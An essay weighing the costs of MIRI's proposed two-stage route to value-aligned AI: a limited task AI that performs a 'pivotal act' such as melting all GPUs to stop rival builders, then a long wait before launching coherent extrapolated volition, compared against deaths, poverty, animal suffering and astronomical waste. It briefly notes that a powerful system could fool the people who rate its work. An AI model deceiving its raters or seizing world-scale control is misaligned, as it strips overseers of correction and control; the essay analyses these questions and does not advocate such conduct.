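# The moral costs of delaying a value-aligned AI through an interim stage

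## The two-stage plan and the waiting period it creates

Some AI safety researchers expect human-level general AI to arrive before anyone knows how to give a machine good long-term goals. They propose first building a limited system and using it to stop anyone from destroying the world with a more dangerous AI. People would then take their time developing a second system that acts autonomously on what humanity values. The waiting period between these two stages would be of uncertain length. During it, people would continue to suffer and die, the settlement of space would be delayed, and whoever held power at the start might still hold it at the end. How much added safety would justify those losses depends on ethical views as well as forecasts.

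The plan comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders set up the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. If that were true, there would be little to gain by waiting. Yudkowsky decided it was false, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

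### Task AI and value-aligned AI

A task AI carries out limited orders from people and does not pursue long-term goals of its own. Each order must be one that a bounded amount of work and resources can finish, according to *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) "Paint this car pink" is such an order, but "make as many cars pink as possible" is not, because more effort would always produce more pink cars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A value-aligned AI is a sovereign with the right goals, one that people trust to act by itself on what they value or would value on reflection.

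Arbital gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its user about an ambiguous order, if it notices the ambiguity. Its builders can limit its power to what the job needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its users also have less to explain. Conveying what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients is hard, but conveying everything that matters is probably harder. Even so, the entry describes the gain as at most a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is that the people who command a genie are tempted by their unusual power for as long as they use it, whereas the makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly while building it.

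In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the genie is easier to build. She argued that what an agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical description, whereas an order to do a job "without undesirable side effects" relies on a great deal of human judgement about which side effects are undesirable. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) for human beings. Extracting one, he argued, would mean learning from safe, weak systems what people want from options that only a dangerously powerful system could offer, and such a system could fool the people who rate its work.

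The most important order in the plan is to carry out a pivotal act, an action powerful enough to prevent other builders from destroying the world with their own AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that makes self-replicating nanomachines to melt all GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He chose it to show the scale of the act and does not recommend it.

For the second system, Yudkowsky proposed a goal he calls coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines this as doing what people now alive would want the AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast and consider all the arguments, and understood and governed themselves better. Similarly, if a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade because your friend would want it if they had seen inside. The AI would act only where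 most people, with these improvements, would agree. Nearly everyone might want a machine not to kill them and still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone.

Yudkowsky does not want anyone to attempt CEV first. The mission is open-ended, and phrases such as "know more" already depend on human values, so builders might first need an AI that can learn what people mean and only then ask it to work out CEV. Mistakes in such a proposal can also go unnoticed for years. Arbital had pointed to Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for rival views bargain over decisions, as a way to protect minorities who care strongly about something. Thomas Cederborg noticed that in the original version, if bargaining fails, the delegates fall back on a lottery to choose a dictator. If 1 per cent of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else,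 and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99 per cent. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand control of the whole future in return for a deal. Yudkowsky accepted the point in 2023. He added that CEV was probably never a good thing for people of present intelligence to try to implement, however long they deliberated, which suggests that waiting by itself may not be enough.

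### MIRI's chain of steps

In December 2017, MIRI published a list of eight steps that starts with the outcome and works back to the present. For each step, MIRI looked for the most likely way it could come about.

The list starts with a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that people can say very little with confidence about what such a future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one picture of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. So an interim stage has to come first, a stable period in which decision-makers improve their judgement and perhaps solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. Reaching it requires ending the "acute risk period", when somebody could destroy the world soon after learning how to build AGI. Ending that period takes some new technology, which MIRI thought would most likely come from a task AI working on a small number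 of concrete science and engineering problems. That requires a "minimal aligned AGI". The remaining steps describe the project that builds it, which must be trustworthy, secure and far enough ahead of its rivals to spend time on safety. Its staff must also understand how their system solves problems, which requires steering early towards designs that people can understand.

The first stage has much less time available than the second. Yudkowsky guessed that, at best, only a very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years before it spread, and someone would have to perform the pivotal act in that time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, writing in the same comments, did not think anyone could get CEV running so fast. He also thought a rushed CEV that was 95 per cent correct would carry a far larger risk of vast suffering than a rushed task AI that was 95 per cent correct.

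*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects two misreadings of the list. MIRI meant the list as the course of events that would surprise it least if things went well, not as its own programme of work. "Minimal" refers to capabilities and does not give builders permission to skimp on safety. They should work as hard as they can on alignment and also leave out every ability that the pivotal act does not need, because each one adds another point of failure.

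### The argument over waiting

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Mitchell Porter asked how anyone could keep the whole world from building unsafe AI during the stable period. After hearing the answer, he objected that the plan amounted to taking over the world first and deciding afterwards what to do with the power. He wanted researchers to start on the theory of CEV straight away, finish it before AGI arrives and spread it widely, so that whoever builds AGI first already knows what to do. Porter admitted that both hopes were utopian. His own depends on flawed people finishing the theory in advance, while MIRI's depends on flawed people wielding superhuman power for a long time without ruining everything.

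Bensinger replied that a project which rushes to CEV takes just as much control of the world's course and merely spends less time choosing a direction. He expected a sound CEV to need decades of experience with working AGI and much more progress on how moral reasoning works. He conceded that some length of wait would clearly lose more than it gains. He thought the loss would be mostly negentropy, roughly the universe's stock of usable energy, because stars burn their fuel and cosmic expansion carries them out of our reach while we wait. He gave much less weight to the chance that waiting an extra five years would lead the task AI's operators to grow corrupt or blunder. He also did not see why three more years of that danger should be worse than launching CEV with no experience of working AGI.

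Bensinger also denied that the plan obliges anyone to wait. If CEV turned out to be easy, people could launch it soon after the pivotal act. The first stage gives humanity the option of waiting, and he thought that even someone who doubts we will need that option should not count it as a harm.

This is a good answer to the charge that the plan prescribes delay, but a weaker one to Porter's worry about the people who would hold the option. The people who command the task AI would have to judge, year after year, that the theory is not ready yet. Porter expected them to become a kind of world government, strongly tempted to intervene in matters unrelated to unsafe AI. He added that suppressing one kind of chip would not work forever, because people can compute by other means. He also thought that, with AI's help, people would work out CEV fairly quickly or not at all.

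Bensinger agreed that the situation would be fragile and suggested that their only real disagreement was about how hard CEV is. Porter did not accept this, since he also doubted that anyone could stop the world. He was right to treat these as separate questions, because CEV could take decades and a stable pause that long could still be impossible, in which case neither plan works.

### How long the wait might be, and what could happen during it

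Estimates of the wait differ enormously, partly because some are in subjective time, as the thinkers would experience it, and others are in calendar time. Bensinger spoke of decades or centuries of subjective time, in contrast to a view that the work takes millennia. He thought it might take only a few calendar years with whole-brain emulations, which are human minds running as software on fast computers. He compared the stage to the long reflection, a period that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed for working out what is of value, but he thought the durations they cite were far too long.

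Most of the costs of delay depend on how much calendar time passes. Emulations that think a thousand times faster than we do could get through five hundred years of moral philosophy in six months, so the sick would wait only six months for the result. Less time would be saved if the rest of the world had a say. Bensinger raised the possibility that the operators would hold a long debate with everyone else about whether to use CEV and which version, and that debate would move at ordinary human speed.

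What people do with the task AI in the meantime matters just as much. They might use it only for the pivotal act, perhaps under an order to disturb the status quo as little as possible, so that illness and poverty continue much as before. Or they might also give it jobs such as Arbital's example of curing cancer, which would make the wait far easier on those who live through it. MIRI's hopes lay partly with this more helpful stage. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* describes a good project as one committed to the immediate welfare of people today as well as to the far future. But the advice to leave out unnecessary abilities is a reason against assigning these extra jobs, since a system that can cure cancer may need skills that the pivotal act does not, and somebody has to make those skills safe. Once no rival is forcing them to hurry, the operators could add abilities gradually.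 Bensinger described something similar, a ratchet in which each improvement in alignment lets people safely use more of the AI's capabilities, some of which then help with the next improvement.

MIRI no longer rests its hopes on a task AI. By January 2024 it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that governments might act, so it turned to seeking an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China, and later other countries, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 took, but would still allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. In 2024 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague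 Nate Soares also held that people should enhance human intelligence, for instance through brain emulation, and leave alignment to the smarter minds that result. This plan also creates a waiting period, but without a task AI to ease it. MIRI wants the wait to last "for as long as necessary", although in 2024 it wrote that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy.

### Terms for weighing the wait

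The cost of delay is what people lose because the value-aligned AI comes later, assuming an earlier launch would have worked. Since it might not have worked, any decision about when to launch must also consider the chance of disaster. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include a pandemic that could kill everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Launch risk is the one-off chance that launching the value-aligned AI ends in catastrophe, for instance because its makers got CEV subtly wrong. Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe while they delay the launch, for instance from a nuclear war or a rival AI that the task AI fails to stop.

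Waiting lowers the launch risk, but the background risk accumulates in the meantime. In a hypothetical case, fifty years of work would cut the launch risk from 10 to 5 per cent. An immediate launch would then have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the background risk is 0.05 per cent a year, waiting raises that chance to 0.9995⁵⁰ × 0.95, or about 93 per cent. If the background risk is 0.2 per cent a year, waiting lowers the chance to about 86 per cent.

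This arithmetic leaves out what people lose during the fifty years, and which losses count depends on the moral view. A person-affecting view considers only how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway. If a woman of seventy dies ten years into the wait, when a value-aligned AI could have saved her, her death counts as a loss. An impersonal view also counts the missing life of a child who would have existed only if the settlement of space had begun sooner. Bensinger's burnt-out stars matter chiefly on the impersonal view, because most of the people they could have supported will now never exist. He did not mention those who die during the wait, who make up much of the loss on a person-affecting view.

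## The suffering and death that continue, and how much a narrow system could relieve

About 63 million people died in 2025, or 173,000 a day, according to Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), an Our World in Data page that is kept updated with United Nations estimates. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses a slightly lower figure of 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. If the task AI only stopped rival AI from destroying the world, people would keep dying at nearly the same rate.

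The UN expects yearly deaths to keep rising for decades as the world's population ages, until they catch up with births, of which there were 132 million in 2025. So the deaths during a fifty-year wait would total well over fifty times the current yearly number.

Chronic illnesses such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes cause roughly three quarters of deaths, and many people live with them for decades before they die. UN News' *Chronic diseases taking ‘immense and increasing toll on lives’, warns WHO* (2023) reports that the risk of dying early from such a disease has fallen since 2000, but the total still grows because more people live long enough to fall ill. These figures are rough. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 61 million people died in 2023, but countries reported a cause for only about a third of them.

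Extreme poverty fell for a long time and then stopped falling. Around 2.3 billion people lived on less than $3 a day in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number at 811 million today, or one person in ten, and the rate has not changed since 2019. (The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million.) Another 2.9 billion people live on between $3 and $8.30 a day, and a single misfortune could push most of them back into extreme poverty. Without stronger growth, the World Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than now. An AI that preserved the world as it is would therefore preserve one in which the poorest are no longer catching up.

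People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most are chickens, and most of those spend their lives in factory farms. The number of fish killed, both farmed and wild-caught, is much larger. Nobody has a good count of wild animals, but the way many of them breed suggests that most die young. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, and in a stable population only about two of her young will live to breed. Nobody knows whether fish can suffer, or how early in life, so it is unclear whether these early deaths are a vast harm.

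### Wrongs nobody has noticed

The list is probably incomplete. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is likely to be committing some grave wrong without knowing it. The wrong he has in mind is closer in seriousness to slavery than to an insult, is done on a huge scale, and is the responsibility of much of society.

Williams's argument is partly historical. The Romans thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they owned slaves and crucified people. Williams doubts that anyone can name a society before ours that did not oppress some group for no good reason, exploit foreigners or torture prisoners, and he suspects that many of those responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. He reasons that ours is probably not the first generation to get everything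 right, because that generation will most likely have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

He also argues from the number of ways to go wrong. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident that abortion is not a moral catastrophe, 95 per cent confident that the American rate of imprisonment is not one, and so on for fifteen separate issues. If the issues are independent, your confidence that none of the fifteen is a catastrophe should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so you should think it more likely than not that at least one is.

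The figure depends heavily on how the possible mistakes are related. Some exclude each other, as Williams points out, since we cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen excluded each other, the chance of one of them would rise from 54 to 75 per cent. But mistakes can also occur together. Someone who is wrong about which beings matter may be wrong about pigs, fish and fetuses. If all fifteen always occurred together, the chance of any catastrophe would be only 5 per cent. A modest version of the argument still holds, because even five independent possible mistakes, each with a 5 per cent chance, leave a 23 per cent chance that something is badly wrong.

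Williams addresses moral realists, who think moral claims can be true or false regardless of what people believe. People who aren't moral realists can have a similar worry, that we are doing things we would condemn if we knew more and thought longer. CEV is supposed to determine whether we are.

Under the two-stage plan, nobody can order a task AI to stop a wrong that nobody has recognised. A value-aligned AI might discover such a wrong, and so might people. Williams concludes that we should treat moral inquiry as urgent and keep our institutions flexible enough to change quickly. Until someone discovers the wrong, its effects belong among the possible harms of waiting, but no one can quantify them.

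### What counts as a cost of delay

A harm results from the delay only if a value-aligned AI would have removed it, the earlier launch would have worked, and the task AI could not have removed it in the meantime. Much of the suffering during the wait does not meet all three conditions.

Suppose a man dies of a stroke during the interim stage. If an earlier launch would have killed everyone, the wait did not cause his death. Now suppose a woman dies of a disease that the task AI could have cured, but its operators never asked it to. Her death results from how they used the task AI, and they could have prevented it without launching anything else. Whether they are to blame is a separate question. "Could" here has to mean "could without serious danger", because danger is the operators' reason for leaving some abilities out.

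Before a launch, nobody knows whether it would work, so a decision about waiting needs an expected cost:

**expected yearly cost of delay = yearly burden × removable share × chance of success**

The yearly burden is the size of the harm each year, such as the number of deaths. The removable share is the part that a value-aligned AI would remove but the task AI could not. The chance of success is the chance that the earlier launch would have worked. This product excludes the damage from a failed launch, which is already counted as launch risk.

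This example uses Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year. He assumes that after a successful launch, people of every age would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today, about 0.7 per 1,000 a year. The present world rate is 7.7 per 1,000, according to INED's *All countries*, a table of UN figures from the French institute for population studies. A fall from 7.7 to 0.7 would prevent about 91 per cent of deaths, so the example assumes that a value-aligned AI would prevent 90 per cent. If the task AI could prevent 20 per cent, all of which the value-aligned AI would also have prevented, the removable share is 70 per cent. The example also assumes a launch risk of 10 per cent, and therefore a 90 per cent chance of success.

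62 million × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 39 million deaths for each year of delay

Williams cites a similar figure from an earlier remark by Bostrom, that a one-year delay in curing old age would lead to more deaths than there are people in Canada.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the task AI could prevent no deaths, each year of delay would lead to 50 million additional deaths. If it could prevent 60 per cent of deaths, that figure would fall to about 17 million. If it could prevent 20 per cent but the earlier launch had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the expected figure would be about 4 million. Many people would still die during the wait in this last case, but most of them would probably have died even with an earlier launch. So the less likely someone thinks an early launch is to work, the fewer deaths they should attribute to postponing it.

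A slow rollout of cures is likely, but it does not by itself reduce the number of deaths that result from delaying a value-aligned AI. Suppose the AI prevented 10 per cent of deaths in its first year, 40 per cent in its second and 90 per cent from the third year on. If it launched a year later, the share of deaths prevented would be 10 percentage points lower in the first year, 30 lower in the second, 50 lower in the third and unchanged after that. These losses add up to 90 per cent of one year's deaths, the same as if the AI had worked at full strength from the first day. This holds as long as the yearly number of deaths stays the same and the rollout takes the same course whenever it begins. If people used the wait to build clinics and factories, the later rollout would go faster and the delay would lead to fewer extra deaths.

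The number of deaths is a crude measure of harm, because some deaths take away far more life than others. UN News reports an average of 22 years of life lost per excess death in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, and a child who dies of malaria loses much more. There is also no agreed way to add deaths to years of poverty or to slaughtered chickens, so each burden needs its own calculation.

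The chickens also show how much the harm from delay can depend on the removable share. If people would, on reflection, want factory farming to end, an AI built on CEV would presumably end it, and each year of delay means that tens of billions of animals either miss out on a better life or are born into one not worth starting. If people would still not care, the AI would leave the farms alone, and the delay would make no difference to the chickens.

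### Whether narrow systems would be enough

People disagree widely about how much of this a more limited AI could relieve. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks humanity needs superintelligence for anything close to the best future open to it. A person can hold only a handful of things in mind at once, while a superintelligence might attend to millions. Soares thinks deciding what the future should look like is so subtle that we will do it much better with help from such a mind. He guesses that giving up superintelligence permanently would make the future orders of magnitude worse, and he expects that without it we would eventually lose our part of the universe to aliens or their machines.

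Karl von Wendt's *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023) argues for specialised AI systems. It points out that a world full of cars and aeroplanes would look magical to someone from the seventeenth century, even though each machine is limited to its own kind of travel. Von Wendt expects narrow AI to bring cures for most diseases, longer lives and even the settlement of space. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It can speed up medical research without any picture of the world that includes itself, so he sees no reason why it would seek power.

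He concedes that a collection of narrow systems would never match an aligned superintelligence and might be harder and more expensive to build. It could also help people make weapons of mass destruction, and its systems might interact to form something like the general AI he wants to avoid. He accepts these drawbacks because he suspects that nobody can ever prove a self-improving AI is aligned.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, takes a similar position but would permit a wider range of systems. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and that systems that don't combine all three could still give humanity almost everything it wants. He thinks medicine does not need a million digital geniuses, because we already have millions of talented people who could use better tools. He admits that cures will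 take longer this way and calls this "a real cost".

Soares and von Wendt disagree less than it seems, because von Wendt compares a future of narrow AI with the world today, while Soares compares a future without superintelligence with the best possible use of everything we could reach in space. Soares expects that people who never built superintelligence would probably still create a very good civilisation by slower means, provided that nothing destroyed them first. Narrow systems could cure most diseases and still leave nearly all of the value that Soares hopes for out of reach. Von Wendt's comparison is the relevant one for a sick person alive today, while Soares's matters more to someone who counts all the lives that a larger civilisation might create.

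Soares is also objecting to never building superintelligence. The two-stage plan does not propose that, and he has supported a two-stage plan himself.

The task AI in that plan would be far more capable than AlphaFold. A machine that could build Yudkowsky's nanomachines could presumably learn a great deal of medicine. How much it helped would depend less on its intelligence than on which abilities its builders would risk giving it and how quickly hospitals and governments could use the results.

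### How fast help could arrive

People have already relieved a lot of suffering without advanced AI. Life expectancy at birth has risen from 46 years in 1950 to 74 today, according to Inter Press Service, and infant deaths have fallen from 138 to 26 per 1,000 births. But these gains went mostly to the young. A person of 65 could expect another 11 years in 1950 and can expect another 18 now. Most of the remaining deaths come from ageing and age-related diseases. Progress there has been much slower, so the old methods may not achieve much more.

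AI has begun to produce new drugs, but testing them still takes years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and then had to test it on patients in early-stage trials like any other drug. A better AI might have found the drug sooner, but doctors would still have needed time to see how it affected patients' lungs.

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of general AI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But if specialised AI led to effective anti-ageing treatments, or made them clearly foreseeable, he thinks people could reasonably wait considerably longer to launch general AI.

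A task AI would probably do little for the dying during a short interim stage and much more during a long one. If it designed a good cancer drug in its first month, and trials and rollout took eight years, a five-year stage would end before most patients had received the drug. In a thirty-year stage, patients would benefit from the drug for over twenty years.

Slow trials also weaken the case for hurrying to the value-aligned AI, at least in medicine. Its drugs would have to pass the same trials as a task AI's unless people trusted it enough to skip them. The more that trials and rollout limit how fast new drugs reach patients, the closer a task AI with equal medical skill would come to saving as many people. The value-aligned AI would keep a large advantage if it could predict a drug's effects so well that trials became unnecessary, or if it could cure ageing and a task AI could not.

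People could also change the rules for approving drugs. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, a forum post, describes approving a drug once a prediction market, in which people bet on the drug's effects, indicates that the benefits and harms are acceptable, with private insurers covering the liability. This might save years, but it would also expose patients to more risk from drugs that turn out badly, and somebody would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

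Aguirre responds that if we wait until we can build superintelligence safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, but if we rush, we could all die. "Almost everyone" is reasonable for a wait of a few years. But at the present rate, about 630 million people would die in ten years, equal to nearly 8 per cent of everyone now alive, and more than 3 billion would die in fifty. For his argument to hold over a wait that long, the kind of tools he recommends would have to greatly reduce the number of deaths.

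### Curing malaria, ending factory farming and redistributing wealth

Medicine looks like the easiest use of a task AI for its operators to justify. Other uses could relieve just as much suffering, but they need wider powers and a position on disputed questions.

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them small children in Africa, and hardly anybody would object to curing it. Designing a vaccine that protects for life after a single dose is a limited task of the kind a task AI needs. But the system would have to understand infection and immunity very well, and the same knowledge could help someone design a new disease. A better vaccine would also not be enough by itself. Scientific American reported in its coverage of WHO's 2026 statistics that malaria had become more common. Bed nets, drugs and vaccines already exist, but many of the people who need them do not get them.

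The AI could avoid the problem of delivery with a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it spreads through a wild population. A drive that made mosquitoes infertile could wipe out the species that carry malaria without anyone visiting a clinic. But mosquitoes cross borders, and the release might be impossible to undo. The method that depends least on human institutions would therefore require the most judgment from the operators, who would be deciding for every country within reach and deciding that the species may go extinct.

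Factory farming is harder because people disagree about whether it is wrong. Williams notes that Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing it is proportional to its consciousness, this is comparable to killing a million people a year. Someone who thinks pigs don't matter would put the figure at zero. Operators who ordered the task AI to end factory farming would be accepting Williams's hypothetical and siding against most of the world's meat eaters. They would also need a way to monitor farms in every country and shut them down.

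They could instead ask for meat grown from cells that tastes as good as chicken and costs less. This is a limited engineering problem, and shoppers would make the moral decision themselves or never have to think about it. It would also work more slowly and might never replace all farmed meat. Cheap cultured meat would ruin many farmers, some of them poor, so this option would not be neutral.

*The future will be weirder than that*, a post about animal advocacy, claims that factory farming cannot survive the arrival of transformative AI. On this view, either AI progress slows down or superintelligence changes the world beyond recognition. An interim stage could be an exception, because its operators would have an AI powerful enough to transform the world but would deliberately use it for very little. Factory farming could then continue for as long as the stage lasted. Wild animals would be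 even less likely to get help, because relieving their suffering could mean redesigning whole ecosystems that many people want left alone.

Redistributing wealth requires no new invention. Giving each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty an extra dollar a day would cost about $300 billion a year, before delivery costs. The actual figure would be lower, because the poverty line uses dollars adjusted for local prices. Donor governments have chosen to give much less than they could afford. According to the UN Statistics Division, their grants for reducing poverty came to $19.1 billion in 2024, about 0.02 per cent of their national income.

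An AI could change this only by persuading those governments or overruling them. It would also have to deliver the money despite wars and failing states, since the World Bank expects 87 per cent of the extremely poor in 2030 to live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or war-torn places, or both. A system that could do all this would be close to a world government. It would also have to decide how much redistribution is fair, and Williams warns that a society can go badly wrong by redistributing too much or too little.

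A task AI could also help reduce poverty through better seeds, cheap power or advice on crops, and few people would object. The World Bank thinks the quickest gains in the poorest economies will come from making farms and household businesses more productive. It estimates that poverty would fall by nearly half if poor workers earned about as much as similar workers who are not poor. A task AI would not relieve any poverty caused by war or by the unwillingness of the rich to share.

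In all these cases the operators can either supply something that people are free to use or order a result. Supplying a vaccine or cheaper meat keeps the task AI's powers narrow and leaves the contested decisions to everyone else, but a good part of the harm will remain. Ordering the result might remove nearly all of the harm, but it would give the system power over people who never agreed to the aim. The operators have good reason to prefer the first option, because they do not yet know how to make an AI they would trust with the second.

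Even the modest version is not completely neutral. If the system can work on only a few diseases at a time, someone must choose between malaria, which mostly kills young children in poor countries, and Alzheimer's disease, which mostly kills people who have already had long lives. But almost everyone would welcome either cure, and disagreeing about the order is much milder than disagreeing about whether to act. The operators could borrow a rule from CEV and take on only jobs that nearly everyone endorses. Aguirre's list of hoped-for inventions gives some idea of which jobs might qualify. He regards cures for disease, longer lives and fusion power as almost entirely good, but considers redesigned humans, nanotechnology and uploaded minds as dangerous as they are promising.

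If its operators hold back where people disagree, the task AI would relieve a growing part of the world's illness and some of its poverty, but would do little about the suffering of animals. A value-aligned AI built on CEV would also hold back where people disagree, but it would go by what people would think after learning much more, while the operators can go only by what people think now. So for contested harms, how much is lost by delay depends on how far people's views would change.

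## Astronomical waste: what later settlement of space costs

While the world waits for a value-aligned AI, some people die of cancer. On an impersonal view, the wait is also bad because it delays the settlement of space, so some people who could have lived never exist. Bostrom (2003) named this loss in *Astronomical Waste*. He described suns heating empty rooms and energy falling unused into black holes, when an advanced civilisation could have used that energy to support people living good lives.

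Bostrom was writing about new technology in general. Under the two-stage plan, delay causes the loss he describes only if the operators do not use the task AI to settle other stars during the interim stage. They would have good reason not to, because a colony that has left for another star is hard to call back, and they would not yet know what they wanted it to do there.

### How Bostrom reached his figures

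Bostrom's example is the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has roughly 10¹³ stars. He borrows an estimate that one star's energy could run a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations a second. The human brain performs about 10¹⁷ a second or fewer, and simulating a mind's surroundings would add little. So a fully settled supercluster could support

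10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay loses around 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Someone who doubts that a simulated mind would feel anything can restrict the count to biological people. Bostrom supposes that about 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star. That makes 10²³ people in the supercluster, and a loss of over 10¹³ lives for each second of delay, compared with about four births per second today.

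He meant both figures as low estimates. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had earlier calculated a loss of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but he assumed that a civilisation could use everything now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

The figures are for a supercluster that is already full, and light takes about a hundred million years to cross it. If waiting one second puts settlement one second behind schedule from then on, the 10²⁹ lives are lost much later, not during that second.

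### Why the same figures favour safety

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, even if bringing settlement forward by one second creates 10²⁹ good lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last for years or decades. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

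Both claims can be true. Suppose the full supercluster would last a billion years, or 10 million centuries. At 10³⁸ lives per century, it would support 10⁴⁵ lives in total. One year of delay loses 10³⁶ of them, while one percentage point of existential risk loses 10⁴³ in expectation, 10 million times as many. The loss from a year's delay is gigantic compared with anything on Earth today, but only a billionth of the total. Assuming biological people instead of simulated minds reduces both losses by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

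This gives a general rule for breaking even:

**years of delay × yearly fraction lost = reduction in risk needed**

The reduction is the fall in the overall chance of existential catastrophe, after adding any background risk that builds up during the wait. A fall from 10 to 9 per cent is a reduction of 0.01. The rule requires a slightly larger reduction than necessary, because a delay loses something only if the later launch works. If the later launch had only an even chance of working, half the reduction would be enough.

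Bostrom's exchange rate implies a yearly loss of about a billionth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gets an even smaller figure from the expansion of space. Because that expansion is accelerating, nothing we send out can ever get beyond a certain distance, currently 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. The volume we can affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, which puts around three galaxies out of reach.

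| Delay | Reduction needed at Bostrom's rate | Reduction needed at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

A long enough delay would greatly reduce the number of galaxies that could be settled. By Ord's figures, waiting 100 million years would lose about 2 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach. These proportions are nearly the same for ships at any speed from 2 per cent of light speed upwards. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, and if the expansion of the universe turns out not to be accelerating, there may be no limit on which galaxies can be reached.

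Bostrom's rate is for lost time and Ord's is for lost galaxies, so a cautious reader could add them to get 1.2 billionths a year. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry that draws on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a cruder estimate. The cosmos is more than 10 billion years old, so its natural processes are unlikely to destroy much more than a ten-billionth of its value each year. A decade's delay would then lose a billionth of that value, while a 0.1 per cent existential risk over the same decade loses a thousandth, a million times as much. The three estimates differ by a factor of ten, which hardly matters beside a gap that large.

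Gains other than lower risk could also justify the delay. Ord points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made ships faster by one part in 5 billion, or improved what people did in each galaxy by the same fraction. The interim stage is meant largely to achieve the second kind of gain. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because the relative loss from delay accumulates slowly.

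These rates leave out galaxies that another civilisation might claim while we wait. If others are already spreading towards us, the yearly loss could be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

### Adding lives together and discounting them

Bostrom calculates his totals by assuming that a happy life is worth the same however many other happy people there are. Many people reject this. If all that matters is how well people live on average at each moment, a full supercluster is no better than one equally happy planet, and the figure of 10²⁹ lives a second no longer matters. But the exchange rate stays the same, because it comes from comparing one year with a billion years, and population size cancels out.

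If each extra life adds less value than the one before, so that the value of all history grows with the square root of the number of people who ever live, then losing a billionth of those people loses only half a billionth of the value, while early extinction still loses almost everything. This makes delay look even less serious compared with the risk of extinction. Bostrom's claim that the waste is enormous requires only that some significant part of what is good adds up across people, and his advice to put safety first requires even less. But he noted that anyone who holds a person-affecting view must also value speed, so that people alive now survive long enough to benefit.

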